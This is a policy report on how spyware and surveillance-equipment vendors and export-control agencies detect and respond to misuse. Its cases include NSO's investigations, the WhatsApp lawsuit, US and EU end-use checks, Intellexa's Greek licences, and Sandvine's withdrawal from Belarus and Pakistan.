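NSO received 12 reports of misuse in 2020, 11 of them from external whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. It set aside seven because they clearly did not concern its system or contained too little information. It fully investigated the other five. One investigation led to the end of the customer's contract, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open when NSO published the figures.

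NSO describes two of that year's inquiries, one that cleared the customer and one that did not. In the first, NSO met several times with the customer, including the agency's top officials, and asked a local law firm to review the country's law. NSO mentions no examination of the customer's data. In the second, an "extensive data review" helped establish that the agency had targeted a protected person. Two short summaries are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the suspicion that an inquiry based on interviewing the accused will usually clear them.

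From January 2021 to December 2023, NSO received 39 reports through its outside channels and from the media and campaign groups, and it opened 19 investigations. It suspended or terminated six customers, losing $57 million in revenue. It had 60 customers in 2021 and 56 in 2023, so it penalised roughly one in ten, which is probably more than a company would if its investigations were only for show. The lost revenue averages about $9.5 million per customer, which gives NSO a strong reason to accept a customer's doubtful explanation.

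NSO credits its compliance work with a significant fall in reports during 2022 and 2023, but its published figures don't show one. It lists 39 reports for 2021 to 2023, an average of 13 a year, compared with 12 in 2020. Reports may have peaked in 2021 and then fallen, but NSO does not give a figure for each year. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because people report spyware only when they find it.

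The same problem undermines NSO's 2021 statement that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of customers' uses of Pegasus. The percentage counts only uses that somebody detected and complained about. Pegasus is secret by design, so most people targeted never find out.

NSO names none of the customers it dropped, so nobody can check whether they were the ones researchers had exposed. It says its customers' confidentiality requirements prevent it from telling victims what an investigation found, or even confirming that an agency is a customer. NSO has since disclosed less. The Record noted that its January 2026 report gives neither the number of its customers nor the number it turned away or dropped over abuses.

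A vendor's denial can be firmer than its evidence supports. Five months after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, NSO's then chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that he had "started an immediate check" and that the company had nothing to do with the killing. The interview, described in Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*, took place more than a year before NSO adopted its written procedure for investigating misuse. NSO's account of how it works suggests that such a check would have depended on what its customers told it or let it see.

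### What the WhatsApp lawsuit revealed

In October 2019 WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in California for using WhatsApp's servers to target more than 1,400 users' devices with Pegasus. NSO employees had to testify under oath in the case, whereas transparency reports require no sworn testimony.

NSO had long maintained that it does not operate Pegasus and does not know whom its customers investigate. But Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*, reported that, according to the depositions, NSO and not the government customer "installs and extracts" the data from a targeted phone. Both accounts may be true if the customer chooses the target and NSO's systems do the rest. Even so, NSO was much closer to each use than its reports implied.

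NSO's 2023 report describes Pegasus as separate compartments, with technical barriers that keep unauthorised parties away from the logs and the extracted data. If NSO's own systems carry out the installation, the company cannot see the targets partly because it built the product that way. Its customers wanted secrecy, and many would probably have refused to buy a product without it. But other vendors in this position could choose to keep a limited record for investigators.

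The court ruled against NSO in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $167 million, according to Amnesty International's *Global: Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case*. Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* that Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million that October and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

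In June 2026 WhatsApp asked a judge to hold NSO in contempt of a court order. Users had reported suspicious messages (Muncaster, *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts*, 2026). WhatsApp believed the senders were trying to get people to click malicious links to outside websites, as in earlier campaigns (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026).

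In October, Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, for reasons that matter to any vendor hoping to prove a breach in court. WhatsApp relied on one Meta security engineer, who testified to finding 23 new accounts with technical and behavioural traits that Meta had previously linked to NSO. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the engineer found them, because that could teach spyware makers how to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge decided the company had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding the details and had not provided clear and convincing evidence. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the order.

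Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason, saying the case risked exposing vital security information. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her claim is overstated, since WhatsApp had already won the main case, and courts should not punish a company on evidence the company cannot examine. Judges can sometimes review sensitive evidence privately, which seems better than asking them to trust the platform.

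### Who found each breach first

The Guardian and its partners reported Unit 8200's use of Azure before Microsoft's investigators found any sign of it. In 2020, 11 of the 12 reports that NSO examined came from outsiders, and NSO acknowledged in its 2023 report that outside sources had recently supplied the vast majority of allegations. The 2026 contempt case began with WhatsApp's users. In December 2025, Amnesty International published research on Intellexa's internal operations, which a leak had revealed.

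Serbia is the clearest example of outside groups repeatedly detecting spyware attacks. In February 2025 Amnesty reported Pegasus attacks on two journalists there, its third such finding about Serbian civil society in two years, according to The Record. Citizen Lab has since found another infection among Serbian activists, its first confirmed Pegasus case of 2026, according to CyberScoop. Citizen Lab also found that Pegasus had twice infected the phone of a member of the European Parliament committee set up to investigate such spyware. NSO had hosted members of that committee at its headquarters in Israel.

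The public record probably understates what vendors find on their own. A company that warns a customer or refuses to renew a contract has no reason to announce it, whereas researchers and journalists publish what they discover. But NSO wrote its reports to show that its compliance programme worked, so it would surely have included more breaches found by its own staff if there had been many.

Outside investigators have an advantage over vendors because they can reach the people who use a system or are targeted by it. A victim can hand over a phone, and a soldier can talk to a reporter, without asking the customer's permission. Outsiders are less able to establish who was responsible or what the contract allowed, and the vendor's records can help with both. A complaints channel could bring the two sources of evidence together, though people who have been spied on often cannot supply the details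 an investigator needs.

Microsoft's new reporting channel is for its employees. Microsoft's five steps include no similar channel for the people whose calls its customers record. NSO, by contrast, has an email address that anyone can write to.

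## Government end-use checks: licences, certificates and inspections

Unlike vendors, governments can hold shipments at the port, visit buyers' premises abroad and prosecute exporters who lie. But officers visit very few of the organisations that receive controlled exports, and a visit usually shows where a machine is rather than what its operators do with it, so vendors still have to wait for newspapers to reveal who is misusing their products.

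### One export, from classification to penalty

Suppose an American company wants to sell a foreign telecoms operator network-monitoring equipment, like the Blue Coat devices that ended up in Syria. The equipment is dual-use, so the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls its export. The State Department controls exports of most weapons.

The company first classifies the product by checking whether it is on the government's control list. Exporters usually do this themselves from the technical specifications. If the company misreads the list, or interprets it in its own favour, it may never apply for a licence. A new product may also not be on the list yet.

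If the sale needs a licence, the company must name the buyer, the final user and the intended use in its application. Officials at Commerce and other departments screen the names against a watch list, which a buyer can get around by using a new company, and then decide. They processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

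The watch list also had gaps. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined 94 checks related to Russia and Belarus in which officers could not verify the user. Staff had added the parties to the watch list promptly in only 26 cases. In 23 cases they took more than a year, and in 15 they had not added them at all.

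Officials may also ask for an end-user certificate. The buyer signs it, so it is only as reliable as the buyer. Ghana's telecoms regulator certified that it would be the sole user of a Pegasus system, but the system was later found in a private house.

If an application looks doubtful, an officer can visit the named user before the Bureau decides. This is the best time to check, because the goods have not left. The Bureau completed only 54 of these pre-licence checks in the fiscal year ending September 2025, about one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar year 2025.

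A licence can carry conditions, such as who may use the equipment or where it may go. The exporter has to pass these on to the buyer, so they can get lost just as a vendor's own terms can. An inspecting officer needs them too, but the Bureau's staff do not have to obtain a copy of the conditions before a visit. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the Bureau's case system. Staff later found papers for most of these, but they could not find even the officer's trip report for seven.

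At shipment, the exporter or its agent declares the goods and their destination. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau detained 705 shipments and seized 232. A false declaration is hard to spot when all the documents match it, and a second shipper can send the goods elsewhere once they reach the declared country.

After delivery, the Bureau may carry out a post-shipment verification. Its specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky exports. They then notify the foreign government, the company or both, which gives a dishonest user time to prepare before an officer goes to see the goods. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor decides. "Favourable" means the user is complying with the licence and the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or another breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because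 the company refused access or could not be found.

Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the end-use checks in fiscal 2025. Trade-promotion staff, whose main job is helping American companies sell, do some of the others. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that monitoring may be inconsistent without dedicated inspectors.

An unfavourable result should lead to an investigation, but staff had opened no investigative lead in 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks that the Inspector General's auditors reviewed. Cases generally take four to five years. The Bureau opened 290 cases on Russia and Belarus in the period the auditors examined and had closed seven. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, and the head of enforcement,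 David Peters, told Congress that this is too low to deter violations.

Penalties have nevertheless grown. The Bureau counts about $324 million for 2025, including criminal fines and forfeitures, against $16 million for 2024. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the Commerce official who runs the Bureau, adds that administrative penalties had doubled again by July 2026. But a single settlement, with the software company Cadence, made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. The 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, was worth $252 million and accounts for all of the later doubling. The totals show that the Bureau can punish a large American company for an illegal export, but they show little about the foreign buyer, who often keeps the goods.

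### How many exports officers inspect

The Bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Even if each post-shipment check had concerned a separate licence, the total would equal about 6 per cent of a year's applications. The true share of licences checked is probably lower, because the Bureau also inspects exports that needed no licence.

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the Bureau selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. The auditors describe the yearly share as "less than 1 percent", but it was far lower, never rising above 0.013 per cent. Most of these exports were probably harmless, so the low share is not alarming in itself.

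The handling of the selected shipments is more worrying. Officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and another 76 stayed open past the Bureau's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Specialists therefore failed to put the Chinese parties on the watch list in 13 cases where the checks had bad results. The case system sends no reminders, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The Bureau accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

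The Bureau has few people for this work. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). If those 12 made all the embassy-based visits that year, each averaged about 135, or more than two a week. In July 2026, Kessler said there were 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked Congress to pay for 65.

Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for weapons, is smaller and finds more problems. In fiscal 2025 it began checks on more than 390 licences or applications and closed more than 350 cases, 27 per cent of them unfavourable, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The year before, 123 of 341 closed cases were unfavourable, according to an earlier summary by the firm.

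| Programme | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, all countries, fiscal 2025 | 1,840 | no figure in the annual report | no figure in the annual report |
| Commerce, Russia- and Belarus-related, fiscal 2022–23 | 676 | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |
| State, Blue Lantern, fiscal 2024 | 341 closed | 123 (36%) | counted as unfavourable |
| State, Blue Lantern, fiscal 2025 | over 350 closed | 27% | counted as unfavourable |

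### Why an unfavourable rate is not a diversion rate

The State Department stresses, as Jensen noted of its earlier reports, that Blue Lantern checks are not random. Officials choose transactions with unfamiliar parties, sensitive technology or odd shipping routes, so they should find more problems than a random sample would. The results therefore do not show that buyers divert a quarter of American arms exports.

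Many of the State Department's unfavourable results also involve no proven diversion. The most common reason in fiscal 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, and others included insecure storage. Commerce would rate a refusal "unverified". Its unverified and unfavourable results together make up 20 per cent of its Russia-related checks, which is much closer to the State Department's rate than the 6 per cent in the table.

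A few cases can change a regional rate sharply. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in a year, but the region had received only about six of the 292 checks begun in fiscal 2024, or 2 per cent. One unfavourable result in six would give 16.7 per cent.

Checks can also miss diversion. A user can show the officer the goods and move them the following week, and the check would still count as favourable. The Commerce rate also depends on how well staff choose targets, and their methods varied. One specialist searched for exports that were 12 months old and another for exports up to five years old. Most did not say that they used the Bureau's targeting guidelines, and none had carried out a risk assessment. A low unfavourable rate could therefore result from honest buyers or from badly chosen visits.

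### Licences for surveillance exports from the EU

Each EU member state licenses its own exporters under a common regulation. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. They granted 293 licences and refused 13. Most applications, 233, were for systems that intercept telecommunications, and 18 were for intrusion software, the category that includes spyware. Refusals made up about 4 per cent of decisions, down from 6 per cent in 2023, when member states granted 330 licences and refused 20.

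A low refusal rate does not prove that the authorities are lax, because companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused. Outsiders cannot judge from the published figures, which do not show which products went to which countries. The Commission's guidelines of January 2024 told member states to report types of technology and destinations separately, so a reader can learn that someone applied to export to a country but not whether the product was spyware. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies were in the business that fuller figures might identify them.

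Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) draws on freedom-of-information requests to all 27 EU member states. Many answers were incomplete, but they showed licensed surveillance exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have records of using such tools against critics. Human Rights Watch (2026) then published Bulgarian licensing records for the surveillance company Circles, which listed Azerbaijan and Bahrain among the destinations approved between 2018 and 2023. Circles did not reply to four letters.

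The EU collects more information about exporters than about users. Member states reported 1,353 compliance audits, 270 infringements and 144 penalties in 2024 for all dual-use goods, but the enforcement figures include no count of visits to final users abroad. Member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the rules.

### The rule for products not on the list

Article 5 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 covers items that are not on the control list but are "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority informs it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns through its own checks that an item is intended for any of these uses, it must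 tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The regulation's weakness is the word "aware", because companies are not required to search for risks, and one that asks few questions has little to report. The Commission's October 2024 guidelines list warning signs, such as a buyer's past use of similar products for repression, and name facial recognition, location tracking and video surveillance as technologies that may call for care. However, these checks are only recommended. Germany's export office is stricter and warns exporters that wilfully looking away may count as awareness.

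The definition also leaves out general-purpose AI models, since they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. Their developers could probably export them without considering Article 5. A company that built such a model into a tool for secretly searching intercepted calls might well need a licence. That would make the integrator responsible, which is sensible because the integrator knows what the finished product does.

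In 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole regulation, as Article 26 requires. It took public comments until 15 October, according to *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. It must report its main findings to the European Parliament and the member states. Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to make due diligence compulsory and to publish the exporter, the final user and the decision for every licence application. Publishing these details would probably do more good, because journalists and researchers could then compare licences with what they find on victims' phones.

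### Predator: when the licensing state approves

A spokesman for the Greek foreign ministry confirmed that one of its departments issued two export licences to Intellexa, the maker of Predator, on 15 November 2021. The licences allowed a sale to Madagascar, according to iGuRu's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. More inspectors would not have helped in this case, because the licensing authority itself approved the sale.

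Predator is intrusion software, which was already on the control list, so the problem was not the gap that Article 5 was meant to fill. Regulation 2021/821 had applied for nine weeks by then, although applications made before it took effect still came under the older rules. The new regulation directs officials to consider the risk of internal repression and refers them to common EU criteria, under which they should refuse where there is a "clear risk" of it. Greek officials could consider the risk and still approve the export.

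Ioannis Smyrlis, the official who authorised the sale, later resigned. Stockwatch reported that he also chaired Enterprise Greece, the agency that promotes Greek trade and investment. He was therefore responsible both for attracting business and for refusing some sales, which may or may not have influenced his decision.

The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis had asked the authorities for figures showing whether they had licensed such exports, but got no answer. Lighthouse Reports' *Flight of the Predator* later reported that an aircraft linked to Predator's Israeli owner had delivered surveillance technology to a paramilitary force in Sudan in May 2022. The flight shows how a product can also travel outside the licensing system, and nobody has shown that the two confirmed licences covered it. Witnesses made a broader allegation to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, that Greek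 licences had helped Predator reach Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Madagascar and Bangladesh, according to Greek City Times' *EPPO Goes After Government-Linked Greek Spyware Company* (2023). The government at first denied any involvement, then said it was checking whether officials had followed the procedures.

OCCRP's *Spyware Firms in Athens Raided after Greece Bans Their Sale* reports that Greece has since made selling or possessing spyware a crime with a minimum sentence of two years, and that police raided spyware firms in Athens. In February 2026 an Athens court sentenced Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three others to 126 years and eight months each, but suspended the sentences pending appeal. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) calls the convictions rare accountability, but they arose from the wiretapping scandal in Greece, not the exports. In July 2024 Greece's Supreme Court had cleared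 the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing.

The licence protected the exporter in this case, because Intellexa could point to state approval. An inspector in Madagascar would presumably have found Predator at the location listed in the paperwork. In Poland, too, Pegasus stayed with the agency that had bought it. End-use checks are mainly good at detecting goods that have reached unapproved users, but spyware abuses often involve the approved customer.

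Inspectors also face diplomatic pressure when the user is a foreign government. Since 2019, the State Department has reported to Congress three end-use violations involving government arms transfers, but GAO found that the department could not show whether it had assessed most known incidents against the legal criteria for reporting them.

### Listing a company

A government can restrict exports to companies it distrusts instead of judging each use. The US Entity List names foreign parties to which American exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. Exporters can check a listing easily because they only need to establish who the customer is. The United States has listed buyers and also surveillance vendors, including NSO Group in 2021 and the Canadian company Sandvine in 2024.

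How much a listing restricts exports depends on how officials handle licences. The Bureau says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for exports to listed companies, mostly the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and that it granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The difference is large, even though the Bureau's report is openly partisan about its predecessors.

Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then postponed the rule for a year, to November 2026, according to Paul, Weiss. Listing a vendor also has limited effect if its customers move to a competitor. OCCRP, citing the New York Times, reports that Intellexa gained popularity as NSO was blacklisted.

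### AI chips: the newest test

Smugglers have moved large quantities of advanced AI chips, even though end-use controls should work better on chips than on spyware. Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, and the United States cares a great deal about keeping them out of China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI policy, cites Justice Department cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, often sent through shell companies and intermediaries in countries with weak enforcement.

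The largest case is *United States v. Liaw*. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The charges are unproven and carry up to 20 years in prison. In the Syrian case a distributor deceived the vendor, but here prosecutors allege that a senior person at the vendor took part. A certificate that the vendor collects gives little protection if the vendor's own executives know it is false.

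The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting around the controls through other countries, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau says the rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry". It instead issued guidance to companies on preventing diversion, which leaves much of the work to sellers, who earn money from the sales. It also concluded agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that attach security conditions to chip sales.

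### What an inspector could check in software

An officer inspecting servers can count them, compare their serial numbers with the shipping papers and look at the room they are in. Someone has to account for any that are missing. The inspection does not show who is using the servers, because a customer in another country can rent their computing power over the internet while they stay in the declared data centre. To identify users, the officer would also need the operator's customer records.

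An officer can verify less about an installed program than about physical equipment. The officer could confirm that the program is on the declared computer, which version it is and how many users or targets the licence key allows. For an AI model, a digital fingerprint of the file would show whether it was the model named in the licence. These checks would not rule out other copies, because copying software leaves the original in place.

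Logs that the user cannot alter, like those NSO describes for Pegasus, are more informative. A licensing state could make inspectors' access to these logs a condition of export, which would end the vendor's dependence on the customer's permission. Even then, as in the Polish case, an inspector could not tell from a log whether the stated reason for the surveillance was honest. Many governments would also refuse to show foreign officials whom they are investigating, some with good reason.

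The recent American software cases avoid this problem by concentrating on the recipient, so investigators did not have to show how anyone had used the software. Cadence paid its penalty for sending chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese parties, and Bosch agreed to penalties of $36 million in a case involving automotive software and microelectronics that reached a listed company.

If the customer only has remote access, there may be no copy abroad to inspect. The useful evidence is in the provider's records of accounts, payments and network addresses, and in any customer requests it has stored. An inspector would visit the provider, much as EU authorities already audit exporters. The provider's home government could demand these records far more easily than an embassy officer could search a foreign ministry.

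That would also expose customers' confidential work to another state. Foreign governments already worry about this when they buy American cloud services, and routine inspections could push them towards suppliers that keep no records, or towards models they can run themselves. An inspection limited to account holders, resellers and usage volumes would be less intrusive. It could find an undeclared reseller or a buyer on a sanctions list, but it would rarely catch an approved customer doing something forbidden.

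## Technical limits and cut-off: what a vendor can still switch off

A vendor that decides a customer has broken its rules can end the licence the same day. The customer may still be able to use the product, depending on whether it needs a server, a licence key or regular updates from the vendor. A vendor can also build in a limit beforehand, so that the product won't work against phones in a forbidden country even if nobody discovers a breach.

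### What stops, and how soon

A vendor can immediately cut off the parts of a product that run on its own servers, as Microsoft did when it disabled storage and AI services that Unit 8200 was using. Hacking Team hosted its South Korean customer's attacks on its own servers, so it could probably have stopped new attacks the same way.

A licence key can carry an expiry date, after which the software stops running. The vendor needs no connection to the customer for this, but it can't use the key to stop the software before that date. Vendors use expiring keys mainly to make sure they get paid. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship equipment to governments, uses software from the French group Thales to make its licences stop working when a subscription ends. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship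 technologies* (2025) quotes this finding from the news site Follow the Money. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) adds that Geedge's machines will not operate without the Thales component. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but denied that Geedge's software needed the Thales product to function. Even if Amnesty is right, the licences are Geedge's, and there is no sign that Thales could switch off a national firewall by itself.

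Losing updates and support degrades a system more slowly. Blue Coat's devices in Syria probably stopped receiving new website categories, but they could still block sites they had already classified. Customers can also find support elsewhere, as Chinese police do when they use third parties to maintain their old American equipment.

Some vendors can still access a customer's system after installing it. According to Common Dreams, Intellexa had this access to its customers' Predator systems when it recorded training videos that later leaked. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), part of the same investigation, judged with high confidence that the leaked files were genuine. A vendor with that access could probably detect some misuse and might be able to disable the system. Buyers have good reason to dislike this, and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested partly on the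 fear that a supplier could disable its product in the middle of an operation.

Spyware depends on its vendor more than most products do, because it breaks in through flaws in other companies' software, and those companies keep fixing them. On 13 July 2021, Microsoft patched two Windows flaws used by Candiru, an Israeli company that sells spyware only to governments. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) explains that its researchers had recovered a copy of the spyware from the computer of a politically active person in Western Europe and worked with Microsoft, which identified the flaws. Customers who relied on those flaws then needed new ones from Candiru, at least to attack up-to-date computers. A customer that a vendor has cut off gets no replacements, so its spyware should fail against more and more devices. Nobody can predict how long that takes, since a flaw may stay undiscovered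 for years.

A patch affects every customer, including any that obey the rules, and does not stop the vendor from finding another flaw. Candiru survived this patch, and Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* describes later use of its spyware.

Network equipment ages much more slowly. All the traffic already passes through it in the operator's own data centre, so it can sort and block that traffic without relying on a flaw in anyone else's product. Without updates it may fail to recognise a new app, but it can keep blocking a known news site for as long as the hardware lasts. Tools that extract data from seized phones fall in between, because they keep working on older phones while newer models become harder to open.

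### Country blocks in Pegasus and Candiru

NSO says Pegasus cannot hack phones based in the United States, but in late 2021 someone used it against US State Department employees who worked in Uganda or on matters concerning the region. Bing and Menn (2021), in *U.S. State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware*, reported at least nine victims, and Bajak (2021) reported 11. It was the first known use of Pegasus against US government personnel.

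The employees reportedly used foreign phone numbers, so the block may have worked as NSO designed it. Software can easily check a phone number, but the number doesn't reliably show who owns the phone. NSO's contracts forbid targeting foreign government officials wherever they are, and the block enforced only a small part of that rule.

NSO told the Associated Press (2021) that it had "no way to know who the targets of the customers are" and could not have been aware of the case. It also said it had terminated the "relevant customers' access", but did not name the customers. NSO acted a month after the United States put it on the Entity List, while Apple, which had just sued it, was notifying victims around the world.

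Candiru also limited where its spyware could work. A leaked proposal to one customer, which Citizen Lab describes, offered unlimited infection attempts for €16 million, but the customer could monitor only ten devices at a time. For another €1.5 million, it could monitor 15 more devices and infect devices in one more country. For €5.5 million, it could monitor 25 more and spy in five more countries. The territorial limit was therefore partly a way to charge more.

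Under Candiru's fine print, the product would operate in "all agreed upon territories", with a list of restricted countries that included the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran. NSO had mentioned the same list. But Microsoft found victims in both Israel and Iran. Citizen Lab also found a Candiru web address imitating the Russian postal service, though a fake address does not prove anyone in Russia was infected.

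Citizen Lab concludes from the Iranian victims that Candiru's products operate in restricted territories in some situations. The leaked proposal covers one customer, and others may have had different terms. For instance, Citizen Lab believes that someone was operating a Candiru system from inside Israel, and a vendor might well agree to different limits with an agency in its own country. The list of restricted countries could also have been a contractual promise that the software did not enforce. Either way, a company that advertises such a list gives outsiders little assurance unless it also says whether the list applies to every customer and how the software enforces it.

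The countries on the list are mostly powers that could cause serious trouble for an Israeli company, plus Israel itself. The list did not protect people elsewhere. Microsoft counted at least 100 victims, including human rights defenders, journalists and politicians, in countries including Spain, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Yemen. Candiru's infrastructure also included web addresses imitating Amnesty International and the Black Lives Matter movement. A country block can keep a vendor out of a diplomatic crisis, but it does not stop a customer from targeting dissidents instead of terrorists in a country where the customer is allowed to operate.

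### Sandvine in Belarus

Sandvine, a company founded in Canada, makes equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it passes so that an operator can sort, slow or block it. Internet providers use it for ordinary network management. In May 2020 Sandvine demonstrated the equipment to a government security team in Belarus, then shipped it there through a Russian contractor, Jet Infosystems, according to Bloomberg reporter Gallagher. The equipment went into Minsk data centres run by the National Traffic Exchange Center, the state agency that manages internet traffic in and out of the country.

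That August, during protests over the disputed re-election of President Alexander Lukashenko, the agency used the equipment for several days to block social media, messaging apps and international news sites. Bloomberg reported this on 28 August. US senator Dick Durbin asked the Treasury to investigate whether Sandvine had violated sanctions, and some of the company's employees protested. Executives defended the work on an internal call in early September. Chief technology officer Alexander Haväng said "We don't want to play world police," and executives said that they did not regard internet access as a human right.

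About a week later, on 15 September, Sandvine cancelled the deal. It said a preliminary investigation had found that someone had inserted "custom code" into its products to block information during the election. Sandvine said this violated human rights and had automatically terminated the licence. The licence had prohibited such uses all along, and Sandvine had known from press reports for more than two weeks what the agency was doing, although it may have only just discovered the code.

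Sandvine stopped providing updates and technical help, but a spokesman said the equipment would still be usable in the short term. Ten days later, Sandvine (2020) said it had formally demanded its equipment back. It described the agency as its own licensee, so it had the direct legal claim that Blue Coat lacked in Syria. But a Canadian company has few practical ways to make a Belarusian state body return a machine, and there is no public sign that Belarus returned the equipment.

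Freedom House's *Belarus* reports that local and intermittent outages continued afterwards, particularly during the Sunday protests. By one count, Belarusians spent more than 102 hours without mobile internet between 9 August and 29 November. In May 2021 the government gave itself legal power to shut down networks. Freedom House does not identify the equipment behind the outages. The state controls both bodies that connect Belarus to the outside internet, so it can cut the connection without any special filter, and Sandvine's withdrawal could not have prevented shutdowns. The withdrawal may have made selective blocking less effective as the software aged, but nobody seems to have measured that.

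### Sandvine's US listing and its exit from 56 countries

Sandvine had received earlier warnings. Citizen Lab's *BAD TRAFFIC* (2018) found its devices on Türk Telekom's network, redirecting hundreds of users in Turkey and Syria to government spyware when they tried to download ordinary Windows programs. In Egypt, similar devices appeared to be used to make money covertly from advertising and cryptocurrency mining. Sandvine kept selling to such governments for years.

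In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the reasons were mass web monitoring and censorship, and the targeting of activists and dissidents, including by enabling the misuse of spyware. Within months Sandvine had new owners and a new board, its chief executive had announced plans to step down, and the company was preparing to change its name to AppLogic Networks.

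The company also decided to leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit classed as non-democratic. AppLogic Networks says it had already left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. Service to Egyptian government customers would end on 31 March 2025, and service to other Egyptian customers and the remaining countries would end on 31 December 2025. In the meantime, it kept its contractual right to act on breaches. It acknowledged that its response to earlier reports of misuse had been "insufficient".

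The notice period was long partly because the devices are dual-use. They also carry ordinary traffic for millions of subscribers, and AppLogic said it wanted to leave without breaking their connections. Spyware vendors can withdraw without disrupting ordinary traffic. The statement includes no plan to recover equipment, so "end of service" probably means that, as in Belarus, the devices stay in place without updates or support.

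The United States removed Sandvine from the list on 21 October 2024, 14 months before the last of these deadlines. US officials promised to monitor the company and presented the removal as a way to encourage others to reform. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* objected that officials were relying on promises from a press release about a month old. That criticism seems fair, because the government gave up the threat of keeping Sandvine on the list while the company was still serving two dozen of the countries concerned. That threat had produced more change in eight months than the previous six years of reports. Sandvine also named only Egypt among the 56, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the rest.

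### Pakistan after Sandvine

According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the country's national firewall, the Web Monitoring System, started in 2018 with Sandvine technology. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* reports that Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, amid growing scrutiny of its work there. Public criticism probably caused this exit, since the US listing came later.

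Geedge quickly replaced Sandvine, but Pakistan kept a local intermediary and some of the hardware. Amnesty and its partners, including The Globe and Mail, worked from a large leak of Geedge's internal files. According to Amnesty's November 2025 slides, an early version of the new firewall ran on repurposed Sandvine equipment and reused fibre-optic tapping devices made by the American company Niagara Networks. A Hamson, one of three Pakistani companies to which Sandvine had shipped equipment, helped to install and maintain the new system.

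By 8 December 2023 the new firewall was present at several points on the network, including two telephone exchanges and a cable landing station, and it listed about 650,000 web addresses. It can block VPNs, which people use to get round censorship, show which phone and SIM card someone used to visit a website, and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. Pakistan therefore ended up with a system at least as intrusive as the one Sandvine had abandoned.

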